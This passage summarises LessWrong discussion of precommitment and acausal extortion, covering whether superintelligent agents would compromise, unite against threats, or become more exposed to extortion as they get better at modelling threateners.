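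A LessWrong commenter on precommitment argued that logic alone cannot favour the target when two superintelligences can work out each other's commitments. If an abstract argument showed that an agent can always protect itself by committing, the threatener could use the same argument with the roles reversed. The commenter guessed, with little confidence, that two such agents would find a compromise. If each could harm the other equally, they might trade. If only one could do harm, it might make half the threats it could, and the other might give in to all of them.

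The two roles are not completely symmetrical, because nobody loses anything if Alice makes no threat. For that reason, a participant in the January thread expected powerful agents to unite against extortion, since a general rule against it is simpler than any particular reason for it and would make a better Schelling point. But only failed threats destroy anything. A successful threat just moves $1,000 from Bob to Alice, so if Alice expects to succeed, she has no obvious reason to want the rule.

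### Agents that could model a threatener

One commenter on the FAQ about acausal extortion agreed that it probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after advanced AI is developed, whether or not it shares our values. An AI acting for us might be able to model distant threateners well, and then the argument that humans are safe would no longer apply. The commenter therefore wants civilisation to get better at philosophy and AIs to be able to correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to them.

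The concern follows directly from the argument against complying. As an agent gets better at modelling others, it moves closer to the case in which Bob could nearly always recognise a real commitment, so threatening the agent becomes more worthwhile.

Arnold, the LessWrong moderator who wrote the FAQ, is more optimistic and suggests that anyone with a mind large enough to bargain with an AI by simulating it would probably also know how to trade with intelligences that don't practise extortion. But an agent might learn to recognise real threats before it has settled on a policy for answering them, and in a commitment race that would be a bad time to start looking for threats. It could protect itself by settling the policy first, or by choosing not to model likely threateners at all, since a threatener that knew this would again have nothing to gain by following through.
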